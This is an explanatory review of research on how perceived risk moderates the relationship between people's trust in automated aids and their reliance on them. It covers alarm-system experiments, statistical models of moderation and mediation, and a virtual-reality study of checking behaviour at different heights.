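# How perceived risk changes the link between trust and reliance on automated aids

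## Trust, reliance and risk: what it means for risk to be a moderator

An automated aid is a machine that does part of a task a person would otherwise do. An autopilot holds an aircraft on course, a navigation system picks a route, and a chatbot suggests what a set of symptoms might mean. Engineers and psychologists have asked since at least the 1980s why people use some of these aids and ignore others, and much of their work concerns trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the field, concluded that people generally use the machines they trust and reject those they distrust. How closely reliance follows trust seems to depend on how much risk the person perceives.

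Suppose a driver on a motorway has the car's driving automation on and, in clear air, would rate their trust in it at six out of seven. An hour later fog comes down, and the driver can leave the system on or take the wheel. The fog might make trust have more influence on that decision, because a mistake could kill someone. It might instead make people take over however much they trust the system, or make them more willing to leave it on because it could see further than they can. In July 2026 the US road safety regulator was examining nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system was on and glare, fog or dust in the air had degraded what the cameras could see, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026).

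Researchers have argued variously that risk makes trust matter, that it makes people rely less on the machine, and that it makes them rely on it more. Comparing these claims requires fairly exact definitions of trust, reliance and risk, and a way to state what it means for risk to change the link between the other two.

### Trust

Most of the literature starts from one of two definitions of trust. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) wrote about people at work, such as a supervisor who lets an employee handle an important account. They define trust as one party's "willingness" to be "vulnerable" to what another party does, based on the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Being vulnerable here means having something important to lose. Lee and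 See adapted the idea to machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability".

Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition to trust in a party who seems to act of its own volition, a condition that fits cruise control poorly. They also define trust as a willingness, which is close to an intention, whereas Lee and See deliberately define it as an attitude, which comes one step earlier. Lee and See borrowed a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as the attitude and reliance as the behaviour. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) argue in *Trust Us* that the two definitions describe neighbouring parts of a single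 process, in which a person weighs their attitude to the aid against the risk they perceive and so becomes willing, or unwilling, to depend on it.

Trust is a person's attitude that an automated aid will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. Defining trust as an attitude is better for studying how risk affects the link between trust and reliance, because it keeps trust clearly separate from the behaviour it is supposed to predict. Researchers measure trust by self-report, usually by asking people to rate their agreement with a set of statements.

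Both definitions make vulnerability part of trust, which makes some experiments hard to interpret. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, hold that trust becomes relevant only when a person is unsure how well the machine will perform and has something at stake in its performance. Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker, reviewing the foundational theories, likewise conclude that people need trust only where risk exists or they believe it does. If this is true by definition, then finding that trust fails to predict behaviour in a harmless laboratory game shows very little, because the game involved no trust.

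Mayer and colleagues offer a solution when they note that a person who is willing to take a risk faces no risk until they act. Our driver can rate the system six out of seven from an armchair and give it the same rating in the fog. Since people can give the rating at any level of danger, how well it predicts what they do at each level is an open factual question.

### Reliance, and how it parts from trust

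Reliance is what the person does: follow the aid's advice, hand the task over to it, or leave its output unchecked. Verification is the opposite tendency. Someone who compares the aid's output with other information before acting on it is relying on it less, even if they end up agreeing with it. (In research on alarms the words have narrower senses. There, compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means not acting while it is silent.)

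Trust predicts reliance, but far from perfectly. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of people who checked facts with the help of an AI system, self-reported trust correlated at .425 with the tendency to follow the system's recommendation. Trust thus accounted for about 18% of the variation between people in how far they followed it, and the rest came from measurement error and other influences on the choice. People with less trust tended to use the underlying evidence more, though this correlation was weaker (−.29). One of them explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

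Some of the remaining influences on reliance are mundane. Lee and See note that an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. Wisniewski and colleagues give the example of a driver who says they trust the navigation system to find the best route at rush hour but takes the usual road anyway.

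People also rely without trusting. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. From outside, this looks like trust. People can also rely on something they distrust because they lack an alternative. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in interviews with eight graduate students about where they went for help. The students thought AI systems made mistakes but used them heavily, because the systems were available at two in the morning and nobody would think less of them for asking. They trusted teaching assistants but avoided them. Eight interviews can show that this pattern exists, but they are little evidence of how common it is, and the evidence about reliance came from the students' own accounts and stated preferences, not from watching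 them study.

Everyday language often blurs the difference between trust and reliance, and research papers sometimes do too. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions, discuss some of them with a chatbot, and then answer again. When participants weren't told whether their answers were right, a chatbot that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that always argued for the right answer. Although the title refers to trust, these percentages measure reliance. The researchers asked about trust separately, in a survey at the end. A reader who treated the 48% as a measure of trust could not then ask whether trust and reliance go together.

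People may be harmed when their reliance on an aid does not match their trust in it. Lee and See describe Airbus A320 pilots who trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it flew the aircraft into a crash, and paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. The first error is usually called misuse and the second disuse. The usual remedy is calibration, which means matching a person's trust in an aid to how well the aid performs. But Wisniewski and colleagues show that calibration is not sufficient. A person can judge a navigation system's abilities correctly and still follow it when they should not, because they have misjudged the danger of going without it. If risk changes how people act on their trust, calibrating that trust will not by itself prevent misuse and disuse.

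### Risk

In its simplest form, risk is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £10,000 and a one-in-ten chance of losing £100 have the same expected loss, £10, although few people would feel the same about both. "Stakes" refers to the size of the possible loss. Ferronato (2022), in *The Perception of Benefits and Risks as External Variables of Situational Trust*, contrasts a cruise control that misreads the speed, which may lead to a ticket for the driver, with a robotic arm that assists in open heart surgery. Even if the two devices failed equally often, the robotic arm would carry far more risk.

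That product is objective risk. A driver in fog does not have access to it and acts on perceived risk, which is the driver's own judgement of how likely and how severe a bad outcome is. The two can easily differ, for instance in someone who got through thick fog without trouble last week. Researchers have paid rather little attention to measuring perceived risk. Kohn and colleagues matched each component of the model by Mayer and colleagues with the kinds of measure that capture it. They listed questionnaires, behaviour and physiological recordings for other components, but no measure for perceived risk. An experimenter who doubles the stakes without asking participants how dangerous the task felt has changed the objective risk, but can only assume that the perceived risk changed too.

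The source of the risk also matters. Situational risk comes from the task or its surroundings, regardless of who or what performs the task. Relational risk comes from depending on a particular aid. Fog can raise both. It hides traffic, which is dangerous whether a person or a machine is driving, and it can block the cameras' view, which adds a danger only for people who leave the automation on. Stuck, who has built questionnaire scales for both kinds of risk, and colleagues reviewed the limited research available. They report that perceived situational risk affects whether people act on the automation, while perceived relational risk is associated with much lower trust.

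Researchers may mean quite different things by "perceived risk". Mayer and colleagues exclude from it anything to do with the party one might trust. In their model, people act on their trust when it exceeds the perceived risk, so if perceived risk included doubts about the other party, trust would be counted on both sides of the comparison. Wisniewski and colleagues present their model as consistent with this one, but in it perceived risk covers what the person expects to happen without the machine's help. For example, an accident that blocks the road ahead raises the risk of staying on the usual route, which gives the driver a reason to follow the navigation system. Higher perceived risk therefore discourages reliance in the first model but encourages it in the second. Part of the disagreement about what risk does may come from these definitions rather than from experimental results.

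Hoff and Bashir reviewed 127 experiments and in 2015 published a model in which risk is one of the situational influences on trust. Ferronato describes the model as having three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's stable tendency to trust automation, learned trust comes from experience with this system or similar ones, and situational trust depends on the context. Within the situational layer, perceived risks and benefits are grouped with features of the external environment, such as workload and the system's complexity, and separated from the operator's own passing states. According to Hoff and Bashir, these situational factors raise or lower trust and also determine how much trust influences what the person does with the automation.

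### Main effects, moderators and mediators

In the second role, perceived risk is a moderator, a variable that changes how strongly one thing predicts another. Suppose that in clear air, drivers who trust the system leave it on only slightly more often than drivers who distrust it, but that the gap between the two groups is wide in fog. Perceived risk then moderates the link between trust and reliance. A main effect of risk is the average difference in reliance between fog and clear air across both groups. If fog cut everyone's use of the automation by twenty percentage points, the gap between the groups would stay the same, so there would be a main effect of risk but no moderation.

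A mediator is a variable through which one thing affects another. If a driver reads that the car's cameras fail in fog, and takes the wheel because she now trusts the car less, trust has mediated the effect of relational risk on reliance. In moderated mediation, the strength of this indirect effect depends on another variable. For example, an aid's good record may raise trust, and trust may raise reliance more when there is more to lose.

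The usual way to test for moderation is to fit an equation in which trust and risk appear separately and also multiplied together:

reliance = b0 + b1·trust + b2·risk + b3·trust·risk

The researcher estimates the four b's from data. Risk is coded 0 when it is low and 1 when it is high. At low risk the last two terms are zero, and each extra point of trust is associated with b1 more reliance. At high risk each extra point is associated with b1 + b3 more. The moderation is therefore b3, the amount by which high risk steepens or flattens the line that connects trust with reliance. If b3 is zero, the lines for low and high risk are parallel.

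The equation also shows that, for a person with a given level of trust, going from low to high risk changes reliance by b2 + b3·trust. Because the same b3 determines how much risk changes the effect of trust, "risk changes the effect of trust" and "trust changes the effect of risk" are mathematically equivalent. Deciding which better describes the driver's thinking requires theory.

An invented example shows how much follows from this. Let reliance be the percentage of occasions on which people leave the automation on, let trust run from 1 to 7, and suppose that

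reliance = 60 + 1·trust − 30·risk + 8·trust·risk

These numbers come from no study. They give the following values:

| Trust (1 to 7) | Reliance at low risk | Reliance at high risk | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 57% | −6 |
| 3.75 | 63.75% | 63.75% | 0 |
| 6 | 66% | 84% | +18 |

Trust hardly matters at low risk, where a three-point increase in trust raises reliance by three percentage points. At high risk, the same increase raises reliance by 27 percentage points. This result fits the view that danger makes trust matter. The last column also fits the other two views, because risk lowers reliance in people whose trust is below 3.75 and raises it in people whose trust is above that.

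Two laboratories could study this same pattern of behaviour with different volunteers and reach opposite conclusions. In the first, average trust is 3, perhaps because the aid is new and the participants are wary. Their reliance falls by six points on average when the risk goes up, and the researchers report that people rely less on automation when it is dangerous. In the second, average trust is 5, reliance rises by ten points, and the researchers report that people rely more on automation when it is dangerous. Both describe their own samples correctly, but neither group would learn why they disagree unless somebody had measured trust and included the product term.

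The coefficient on risk can also mislead. In the example it is −30, which is the effect of risk on a person whose trust is zero. No such person exists, because the scale starts at 1, so it would be wrong to read the coefficient as a large, general fall in reliance. Researchers often shift the trust scale so that zero stands for the sample average. If they did this in the second laboratory, where the average is 5, the coefficient on risk would be +10, with the same data and the same b3. A reader who compares the sign of b2 across papers needs to know where zero falls on each paper's trust scale.

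The same invented numbers can illustrate moderated mediation. Suppose an improvement to the aid raises people's trust by two points. The extra trust adds two percentage points of reliance at low risk and 18 at high risk. A designer who tested the improvement only in a low-risk task would conclude that it barely affected reliance.

So far the example has held each person's trust fixed while risk changed. But relational risk often changes trust too, because whatever makes the situation dangerous also gives people a reason to trust the machine less. A driver whose trust is 6 in clear air leaves the automation on 66% of the time. When fog comes down, the driver remembers that the automation relies on cameras, and trust falls to 4. The equation gives 60 + 4 − 30 + 32, which is again 66%. The fog has lowered trust by two points, but each point of trust now changes reliance nine times as much as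 before. Someone who recorded only how often the automation was on would see no effect of risk.

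## The view that trust guides behaviour only when something is at stake

On this view, a person's trust in an automated aid has little effect on whether they rely on it unless a mistake could have consequences they care about. A visitor with a free afternoon in a strange town may follow a navigation app they don't trust, because a wrong turn would do little harm. If the same visitor is late for a hospital appointment, they will follow the app only if they trust it, and will otherwise stop and ask for directions.

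The idea predates most research on automation. Mayer and colleagues trace it to the psychologist Morton Deutsch, who in 1958 treated having something invested as a precondition of trust. They also cite Kee and Knox, who argued in 1970 that to study trust properly, participants must have a meaningful incentive and know they are taking a risk. Many later experiments on automated aids probably don't meet that standard.

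### Trust has to exceed the risk

Mayer and colleagues turned the idea into a rule in which a person compares their trust in the other party with the risk they perceive in the situation. If their trust is greater, they take the risk of depending on the other party, and if the perceived risk is greater, they don't. Mayer and colleagues add that people can cooperate without any trust when nothing important is at stake.

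The rule explains why trust in an automated aid might fail to predict behaviour in safe conditions. If trust and perceived risk are on the same scale and perceived risk is close to zero, nearly everyone's trust exceeds the risk, so nearly everyone follows the aid. People still differ in how much they trust it, but they behave alike. Following the aid also usually takes the least effort, and when an error would do no harm, even someone who expects the aid to be wrong has no reason to spend time checking it.

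Real people would not apply such a rule exactly. Mayer and colleagues give no formula, but a softer version of their rule might look like this:

chance of following the aid = 1 / (1 + e^−(trust − perceived risk))

When trust equals perceived risk, the chance is 50%. For one person whose trust is 3 and another whose trust is 6, the formula gives these invented values:

| Perceived risk | Trust of 3 | Trust of 6 | Gap |
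|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | almost 100% | under 5 points |
| 4.5 | 18% | 82% | 64 points |
| 9 | under 1% | 5% | under 5 points |

As risk rises from zero, a gap in reliance opens between people who trust the aid more and those who trust it less, as holders of the view expect. But the gap closes again when the danger is extreme, because hardly anyone then follows the aid, however much they trust it. The average chance of following the aid also falls steadily as risk rises, from about 97.5% to 50% to 2.5%. Anyone who accepts the rule should therefore expect higher risk to reduce reliance as well as make trust matter.

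The formula subtracts risk from trust and does not multiply the two. The gap in reliance between people with high and low trust is still small at low risk, because nobody can follow an aid more than 100% of the time. So when a study finds no link between trust and behaviour in a harmless setting, it helps to check whether nearly all participants followed the aid, which would have left trust little room to affect what they did.

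A literature review by Patton and Wickens (2024), *The relationship of trust and dependence*, found that the correlation between people's trust in automation and their dependence on it was, on average, quite low. If trust guides behaviour only when something is at stake, that would explain the result, since most of this research takes place in laboratories, where mistakes rarely hurt anyone. But noisy questionnaires and heavy workloads could also produce low correlations, so the view needs more specific evidence. Most of that evidence comes from research on alarms.

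### Alarm studies in which trust explained little

An alarm can sound when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or stay silent when something is (a miss). People whose smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast tend to stop leaving the building when they hear it, so their compliance falls. If the detector once stayed silent through a real fire, they have reason to check the kitchen even when it is quiet, so their reliance, in the narrow sense that alarm researchers use, falls. Because false alarms and misses seemed to affect behaviour separately, researchers proposed that people have two kinds of trust, one in the alarm's signals and one in its silence.

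A mediation analysis should show whether an alarm's errors affect people's behaviour by changing their trust. The researcher estimates how much the error rate changes trust (*a*), then how much trust changes behaviour among people who face the same error rate (*b*). The indirect effect, the part of the errors' influence that passes through trust, is *a* multiplied by *b*. If people lose trust in a bad alarm but act the same way however much they trust it, *b* is zero and so is the indirect effect.

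Bustamante ran such a test in 2009 using structural equation models, which estimate several of these links at once. The alarm's characteristics influenced how people responded, but Bustamante found little evidence that trust mediated this influence. The experiment did not vary risk.

The following year, Wiczorek and Manzey's *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (2010) reported a similar result from a simulated chemical plant. Its 56 participants did two tasks at once. In one, they worked out how much of each chemical the plant needed and ordered it. In the other, containers of finished product arrived every eight seconds, and an automatic check showed a green light if the contents were in order or a red one if they were not. Participants then decided whether to click a "repair" button. They could not inspect the containers themselves, so they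 could base this decision only on the light and their experience of it.

Wiczorek and Manzey divided the participants into five groups of ten to twelve people. The share of alarms that were genuine was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group. Every group had the same detector, which caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones, so the share of genuine alarms varied only with the number of faulty containers. If 50 of 1,000 containers are faulty, the detector flags 40 of them along with 380 of the 950 good ones, and about one alarm in ten is genuine. If 800 are faulty, about nine alarms in ten are genuine.

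Participants first practised on 100 containers and heard a sound after each wrong decision. They then estimated how often the alarm had been right and marked their trust in it on a 20-centimetre line. Two 13-minute working sessions followed. The analysis covered only the second session and the trust ratings participants gave just before it.

In Wiczorek and Manzey's study, people responded to more than 90% of alarms when 70% or 90% of them were genuine, and to far fewer when the share was 50% or less. Perceived reliability correlated with response rate at .65. Trust correlated with response rate at only .35, and with perceived reliability at .30. Wiczorek and Manzey did not find that trust mediated the link between perceived reliability and response rate. The three correlations imply an indirect effect through trust of about .05, or roughly 8% of the total of .65.

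They concluded that participants had worked out which strategy earned the most points. Participants gained two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one. If a share *p* of alarms is genuine, clicking "repair" earns on average 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 2 points, and ignoring the alarm earns 2 − 4*p*. Repairing is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half, which is about where the response rate jumped. Someone can follow this reasoning without trusting or distrusting the alarm. But when few alarms were genuine, participants responded about as often as they believed the alarm to be right, which wasn't the best strategy. A person who knows that 30% of alarms are genuine would earn more by ignoring every one.

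People who hold this view cite both studies as support, because neither research team varied risk or found that trust mattered. The second study is doubtful support, though, because wrong decisions cost its participants money. They received €7 for taking part and could earn up to €8 more, depending on their performance. The sums were small, but trust still explained almost none of the participants' reliance on the aid.

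Wiczorek and Manzey suggested instead that the ratings may have left out part of trust, because participants could not check the alarms and so could not learn how the system reached its decisions. Oddly, trust was lowest when half the alarms were genuine and somewhat higher when only 10% were, which suggests that people were rating how predictable the alarm was. A standard mediation analysis assumes that trust rises or falls steadily with reliability, so it would tend to miss a U-shaped pattern like this one. The lack of mediation may therefore be due more to the questionnaire than to the stakes.

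### The experiment that varied risk

Testing the view directly requires measuring trust and behaviour at more than one level of risk. Eric Chancey's dissertation at Old Dominion University, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (Chancey, 2016), did this and is the main experimental support for the view. It led to a journal article, *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016).

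Eighty-eight people flew a simulated aircraft as their main task and used a signalling system for a secondary task. Everyone worked with two versions of the system, one right 90% of the time and one right 60%. The errors were mostly false alarms for half the participants and mostly misses for the other half. Chancey also divided the participants into a high-risk group, who were told that performing poorly would make the session longer with no extra compensation, and a low-risk group, who were given no such warning.

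Chancey measured trust in more detail than the earlier alarm studies had. The questionnaire drew on Lee and See's theory that trust rests on three kinds of information about a machine. *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust* (Sato, Islam and colleagues, 2022), which used the same questionnaire, describes these as performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers intended it for). A pilot might believe that a warning system is usually right without knowing how it works, or might understand it well but suspect that its makers cared more about avoiding lawsuits than about helping pilots. The questionnaire had 13 statements, which people rated from 1 ("not descriptive") to 12 ("very descriptive").

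As in earlier research, more false alarms reduced compliance but not reliance, and more misses reduced reliance but not compliance. Trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance. A Bayesian analysis, which can weigh evidence for the absence of an effect as well as for its presence, favoured the conclusion that trust did not mediate the effect of misses on reliance.

Chancey and Handley then estimated the indirect effects separately for each risk group. In the high-risk group, which had been warned of a longer session, false alarms affected compliance through people's beliefs about the system's purpose, and affected reliance through their beliefs about its process. Neither effect was detectable in the low-risk group.

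The experiment tested their proposal that trust mediates only when the person faces a salient choice about whether to depend on the machine and depending on it involves some risk. In the dissertation, Chancey reported that the results generally supported the hypotheses. The need for a salient choice would explain the difference between false alarms and misses. An alarm interrupts the pilot and calls for a decision, whereas silence lets the pilot keep flying without considering the system. If so, people who respond less to false alarms and check more after misses have one kind of trust rather than two, and it affects what they do when something makes them choose.

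The same pair of conditions appears in an older distinction that Mayer and colleagues take from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Luhmann used "confidence" for cases in which people don't consider an alternative, as they usually don't when they leave home each morning without a weapon. He reserved "trust" for cases in which a person chooses one course over another although someone might let them down. On that reading, a pilot who hears an alarm and decides to act on it trusts the system, while one who flies on because no alarm has sounded is confident in it.

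One result does not fit this account very well. In the high-risk group, trust linked false alarms to reliance, even though reliance is what people do while the system is silent and no alarm forces a choice. This indirect effect also looks strange because false alarms had no overall effect on reliance, but two opposing influences could explain it. People who hear many false alarms may come to doubt how the system works and so check more during the silences. However, a system that errs by sounding too often seldom misses anything, so its silence is good evidence that all is well and a reason to check less. If the two influences roughly cancel, the total effect is near zero even though one of them runs through trust.

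It is also unclear which risk is supposed to matter. In the article, the second condition is a risk in depending on the system, but in his dissertation Chancey described it as a recognised risk in *not* depending on it. Under the rule from Mayer and colleagues, the first risk should discourage dependence and the second should encourage it. The threat of a longer session involved both risks, because a participant could perform poorly by acting on a false alarm or by ignoring a genuine one. So the experiment can show whether trust matters more when people have something to lose, but it cannot show that people weigh trust against the risk of depending.

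### How much the experiment can support

Splitting the 88 participants by risk and by type of error leaves about 22 in each combination, although each person worked with both the more and the less reliable system. Estimates from groups this small are imprecise. If trust and behaviour correlated at .40 among 22 people, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −.03 to .70. Two groups with the same underlying correlation could therefore give quite different results, so an effect that is significant in one group but not the other does not by itself show that the groups differ.

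The view also does not explain why purpose should matter for compliance and process for reliance. Chancey measured three bases of trust and two behaviours, so false alarms could affect behaviour by six possible routes in each risk group. If none of the routes were real and each test were independent with a 5% error rate, at least one would look significant about 26% of the time. Two or more would do so about 3% of the time, so chance alone does not easily explain the high-risk results. Chance is a better reason to doubt that purpose and process are the particular beliefs that matter.

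A further analysis in Chancey's dissertation partly answers this objection. In it, false alarms affected behaviour through the three bases in sequence, starting with performance. People might notice that the system is often wrong, conclude that it works badly, and then doubt what its makers intended. The bases would then be stages in one line of thought, and it would matter less which of them reached significance. However, that analysis used the same 88 people, and other samples have shown different patterns. Sato and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment that varied perceived risk and workload. Only trust based on performance reliably changed when people encountered a new warning system.

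The threat was also only some extra unpaid time in a laboratory, which has little in common with a crash. Supporters can reasonably reply that if so mild a threat made trust matter, real danger should make it matter more. But that assumes the effect keeps growing with the stakes, and under the rule from Mayer and colleagues it need not. A mild threat might move people from the top row of the earlier table towards the middle, where trust matters most, while an engine fire might put a pilot in the bottom row, where it matters less.

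Two other experiments are harder to reconcile with the claim that trust guides behaviour only when something is at stake. The first, from Chancey's earlier research, was published as *The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics and Response* (2015). Forty-four people did a similar flight task with a signalling system that was right 90% or 60% of the time. Mayer and colleagues note that trust can be a result of depending on someone as well as a cause, because a good outcome improves one's opinion of the other party. The researchers therefore measured trust halfway through the session, before the behaviour it was meant to predict. Trust partly mediated the effect of reliability on how often participants agreed with the system, even though the listed design had no high-risk condition. Chancey also reports in a thesis on the experiment that trust did not mediate the effects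 on reaction time or any effect of whether the errors were false alarms or misses.

The second is the closest to a replication. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors in a simulated drone collision*, tested an imperfect aid for preventing drone collisions. Chancey was a co-author, as was Yusuke Yamani, who had presented the results a year earlier in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust in Highly Automated AAM* (AAM is "advanced air mobility", the use of new aircraft to carry people and goods over short distances). According to Yamani (2025), the aid was either always right or right 70% of the time, with errors biased towards false alarms, towards misses or towards neither. False alarms reduced compliance more than misses did, but misses reduced reliance more. Trust again mediated the effect of errors on compliance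 but not on reliance.

This result agrees with Chancey's first condition, the salient choice. It is evidence against the second, because trust mediated compliance even though the researchers varied only the aid's reliability. It also weakens the case that purpose and process play separate roles. The aid's errors lowered all three bases of trust in much the same way, which makes it hard to determine which of them affected behaviour.

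Arranged by what participants stood to lose, the experiments do not line up as the view requires:

| Experiment | People | Stakes | Did trust mediate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiczorek and Manzey | 56 | Not varied, but pay depended on performance | No |
| Chancey's earlier experiment | 44 | Not varied | Partly, for agreement with the system |
| Chancey and Handley, low risk | 44 | No added threat | No |
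| Chancey and Handley, high risk | 44 | Longer session for poor performance | Yes, for false alarms |
| Jackson and colleagues | not given | Not varied | Yes, for compliance only |

Flying a simulated aircraft or keeping drones apart may feel serious enough for trust to matter without any added threat, but a supporter who argues this must explain why trust did not mediate in Chancey's low-risk group, who were also flying a simulated aircraft, or among people who were losing money in the chemical plant. If researchers decide how much was at stake after seeing whether trust mattered, no result can count against the view. To support the view, they would have to ask participants how much risk they perceived and show that trust predicts behaviour better among those who perceived more.

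Between 2018 and 2026, no other team appears to have repeated Chancey's comparison of high and low risk. The strong version of the view, that trust has no influence when nothing is at stake, is hard to reconcile with the experiments that found mediation without any added threat. A weaker version, that trust has more influence when people have something to lose, remains plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one small study. All of these experiments used aids that were wrong far more often than most people would tolerate at work. Yamani described error rates of about 30% as unrealistically high, and Chancey's less reliable system was wrong 40% of the time.

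### A later statement of the theory

*The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust*, a 2022 review by Stuck and Tomlinson, makes the fullest theoretical case for the view and sets out an expanded model of trust. It starts from the premise that people need trust only when risk exists or they perceive it. Either can occur without the other. A driver who doesn't know that fog blinds the car's cameras is in danger without perceiving it, so the danger cannot prompt them to consider how much they trust the car. A driver who wrongly believes that the cameras are failing may hesitate although there is no danger. Chancey's requirement that the person recognise the risk covers only the second driver.

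Besides perceived situational and relational risk, the model includes risk-taking propensity, a person's general tendency to seek or avoid risks. Under the rule from Mayer and colleagues, propensity could change how much trust a person needs before relying on the automation. Two drivers might trust the automation equally and see the same danger in the fog, but only the bolder one would leave it on. An experimenter who measured only trust would then underestimate its link with behaviour, because differences in boldness would obscure it.

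The distinction between situational and relational risk may also clarify Chancey's experiment. The threat of a longer session was a situational risk, since it applied to the participant's performance as a whole. The rate of false alarms was closer to a relational risk, because it made this particular system riskier to rely on. If each kind of risk has the effect that Stuck and Tomlinson report, the false alarms could have lowered trust in Chancey's high-risk group, while the threat gave people a reason to act on the trust they had left.

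## The view that higher risk makes people rely less and check more

Risk may also affect behavior directly, rather than through trust. On this view, people who have more to lose from a mistake take back control or check the machine's work, however much they say they trust it. A pharmacist might accept a computer's dose of a mild painkiller at a glance and recalculate its dose of a chemotherapy drug by hand, yet rate the computer as equally trustworthy both times. Checking takes about the same effort at any level of risk, but a missed error does more harm when the stakes are high.

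In the equation for reliance, this view predicts a negative main effect of risk. That alone does not distinguish it from the view that danger makes trust matter, because the rule from Mayer and colleagues also makes average reliance fall as risk rises. But if danger simply makes people careful, those who trust the aid and those who don't should cut back by similar amounts, whereas if danger makes people act on their trust, those who distrust the aid should cut back much more.

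### Early experiments on costly mistakes

Researchers at Georgia Tech gave sixteen people aged 65 to 74 and sixteen aged 18 to 28 a counting task and a decision aid that was sometimes wrong. They varied the cost of a wrong answer and, separately, the cost of verifying the aid's answer. They measured reliance as the percentage of trials in which a participant agreed with the aid without counting by hand. This is a better measure than agreement alone, since someone who counts by hand and reaches the same answer has not relied on the aid.

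People relied on the aid less as errors became more costly. They also tended to rely on it too little, so the higher stakes moved many of them further from the best strategy. Puzzlingly, the researchers reported that people relied on the aid more when verification cost less, although a lower cost should encourage people to verify. Unless that is a wording error, participants were not weighing the two costs against each other.

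*Progress Report Summary*, Rogers's account of the Georgia Tech laboratory's work on technology for older people, appears to describe the same experiment. Older and younger adults did not differ significantly in how much they relied on the aid, but younger adults were more likely to change their reliance when the costs changed. The researchers suggested that older adults may have found it harder to keep track of the costs. If so, raising the costs would change reliance only among people who notice the increase.

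Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, cite a similar result from a driving game that people played at a desk. Players met obstacles that called for ethical decisions, and sometimes burning cars or corpses on the road. They took manual control more often in the more extreme situations. However, some of them may have done so because they wanted to make the ethical decisions themselves rather than because they feared a crash.

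Later researchers give opposite accounts of an experiment on route advice that Perkins and colleagues published in 2010. Participants planned routes with an automated aid, and a cover story about road hazards made the task seem more or less risky. Psychologists at Humboldt University in Berlin, who ran their own virtual-reality experiment, write that participants relied on the aid less when the risk was high. Ebinger and colleagues write that an earlier study did not find less reliance on navigation suggestions in riskier situations. They are apparently referring to the Perkins experiment, since no other work in their reference list fits the description. The two accounts could both be accurate if reliance fell on one measure but not on another. As long as they conflict, the experiment is not evidence for either side.

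The 2020 experiment on risk and workload that Sato and colleagues describe also counts mildly against the view. The experimenters told some participants that they would have to repeat the session if they performed poorly. Those participants perceived substantially more risk than the others, but on average they performed no differently and divided their attention between the tasks in much the same way. Attention is only a rough guide to how much people check an aid, but if risk reliably made people more watchful, we would expect some change in where they looked.

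### Checking an aid at two heights

The Berlin psychologists doubted that a longer session or a smaller payment resembles the danger a pilot faces, so they exposed people to the risk of a simulated fall. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and played an operator on another planet who had to reset faulty equipment on a tall mast by hand. They rode in a small capsule, which stopped either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground, and then walked across a ramp to the equipment, taking real steps in the laboratory.

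Before stepping out, participants had to diagnose the atmosphere. Six of the seven possible conditions would damage the ramp unless participants coated it with the matching alloy. If someone got this wrong, the ramp began to crack, and anyone who did not return to the capsule quickly enough fell for a second and a half before the scene faded to white. The height therefore changed how bad a mistake would be but not how likely it was.

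The diagnosis depended on four readings, including temperature and cosmic radiation. For 31 participants, an aid indicated whether something was wrong and narrowed the possible conditions from six to three. They still had to look at two readings to finish the diagnosis. The other 34 had an aid that named the exact condition and showed which liquids to mix for the alloy. They could act on this without opening any readings, but confirming it required the same two, or all four if the aid indicated that nothing was wrong.

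Both aids were always right, but participants did not know that. The psychologists told them the aid was very reliable and that, for their own safety, they should always verify its diagnosis. Each participant completed 32 trials, switching between the two heights every four trials.

Trust did not differ between 70 metres and half a metre on either of two measures. Participants completed an 11-item trust questionnaire after their first block at each height, and rated their trust from 0 to 100% after their first and last blocks. These measures were sensitive enough to detect other differences. Trust rose over the session as people learned that the aid did not fail, and early on it was lower among people who received a full diagnosis than among those who received a partial one. The psychologists suggest that a full diagnosis put participants in the role of a supervisor who ought to question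 it, whereas a partial one seemed more like a helpful tool.

Height affected checking only among people who received the full diagnosis. They looked at more of the necessary readings at 70 metres than at half a metre, while people who received the partial diagnosis looked at the same share at both heights (interaction between risk and type of aid, F(1,63) = 4.17, p < .05). The partial-diagnosis group could not vary their checking much, because they needed the readings to do the task.

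Participants given the full diagnosis also checked less as the session went on. The decline was much smaller at 70 metres, without the sharp drop that occurred in the later blocks near the ground. These participants took an average of 42.6 seconds per trial at 70 metres and 38.7 seconds at half a metre. They probably crossed the ramp more slowly at 70 metres, but that does not explain the whole difference, because they also took longer before mixing the alloy or extending the ramp.

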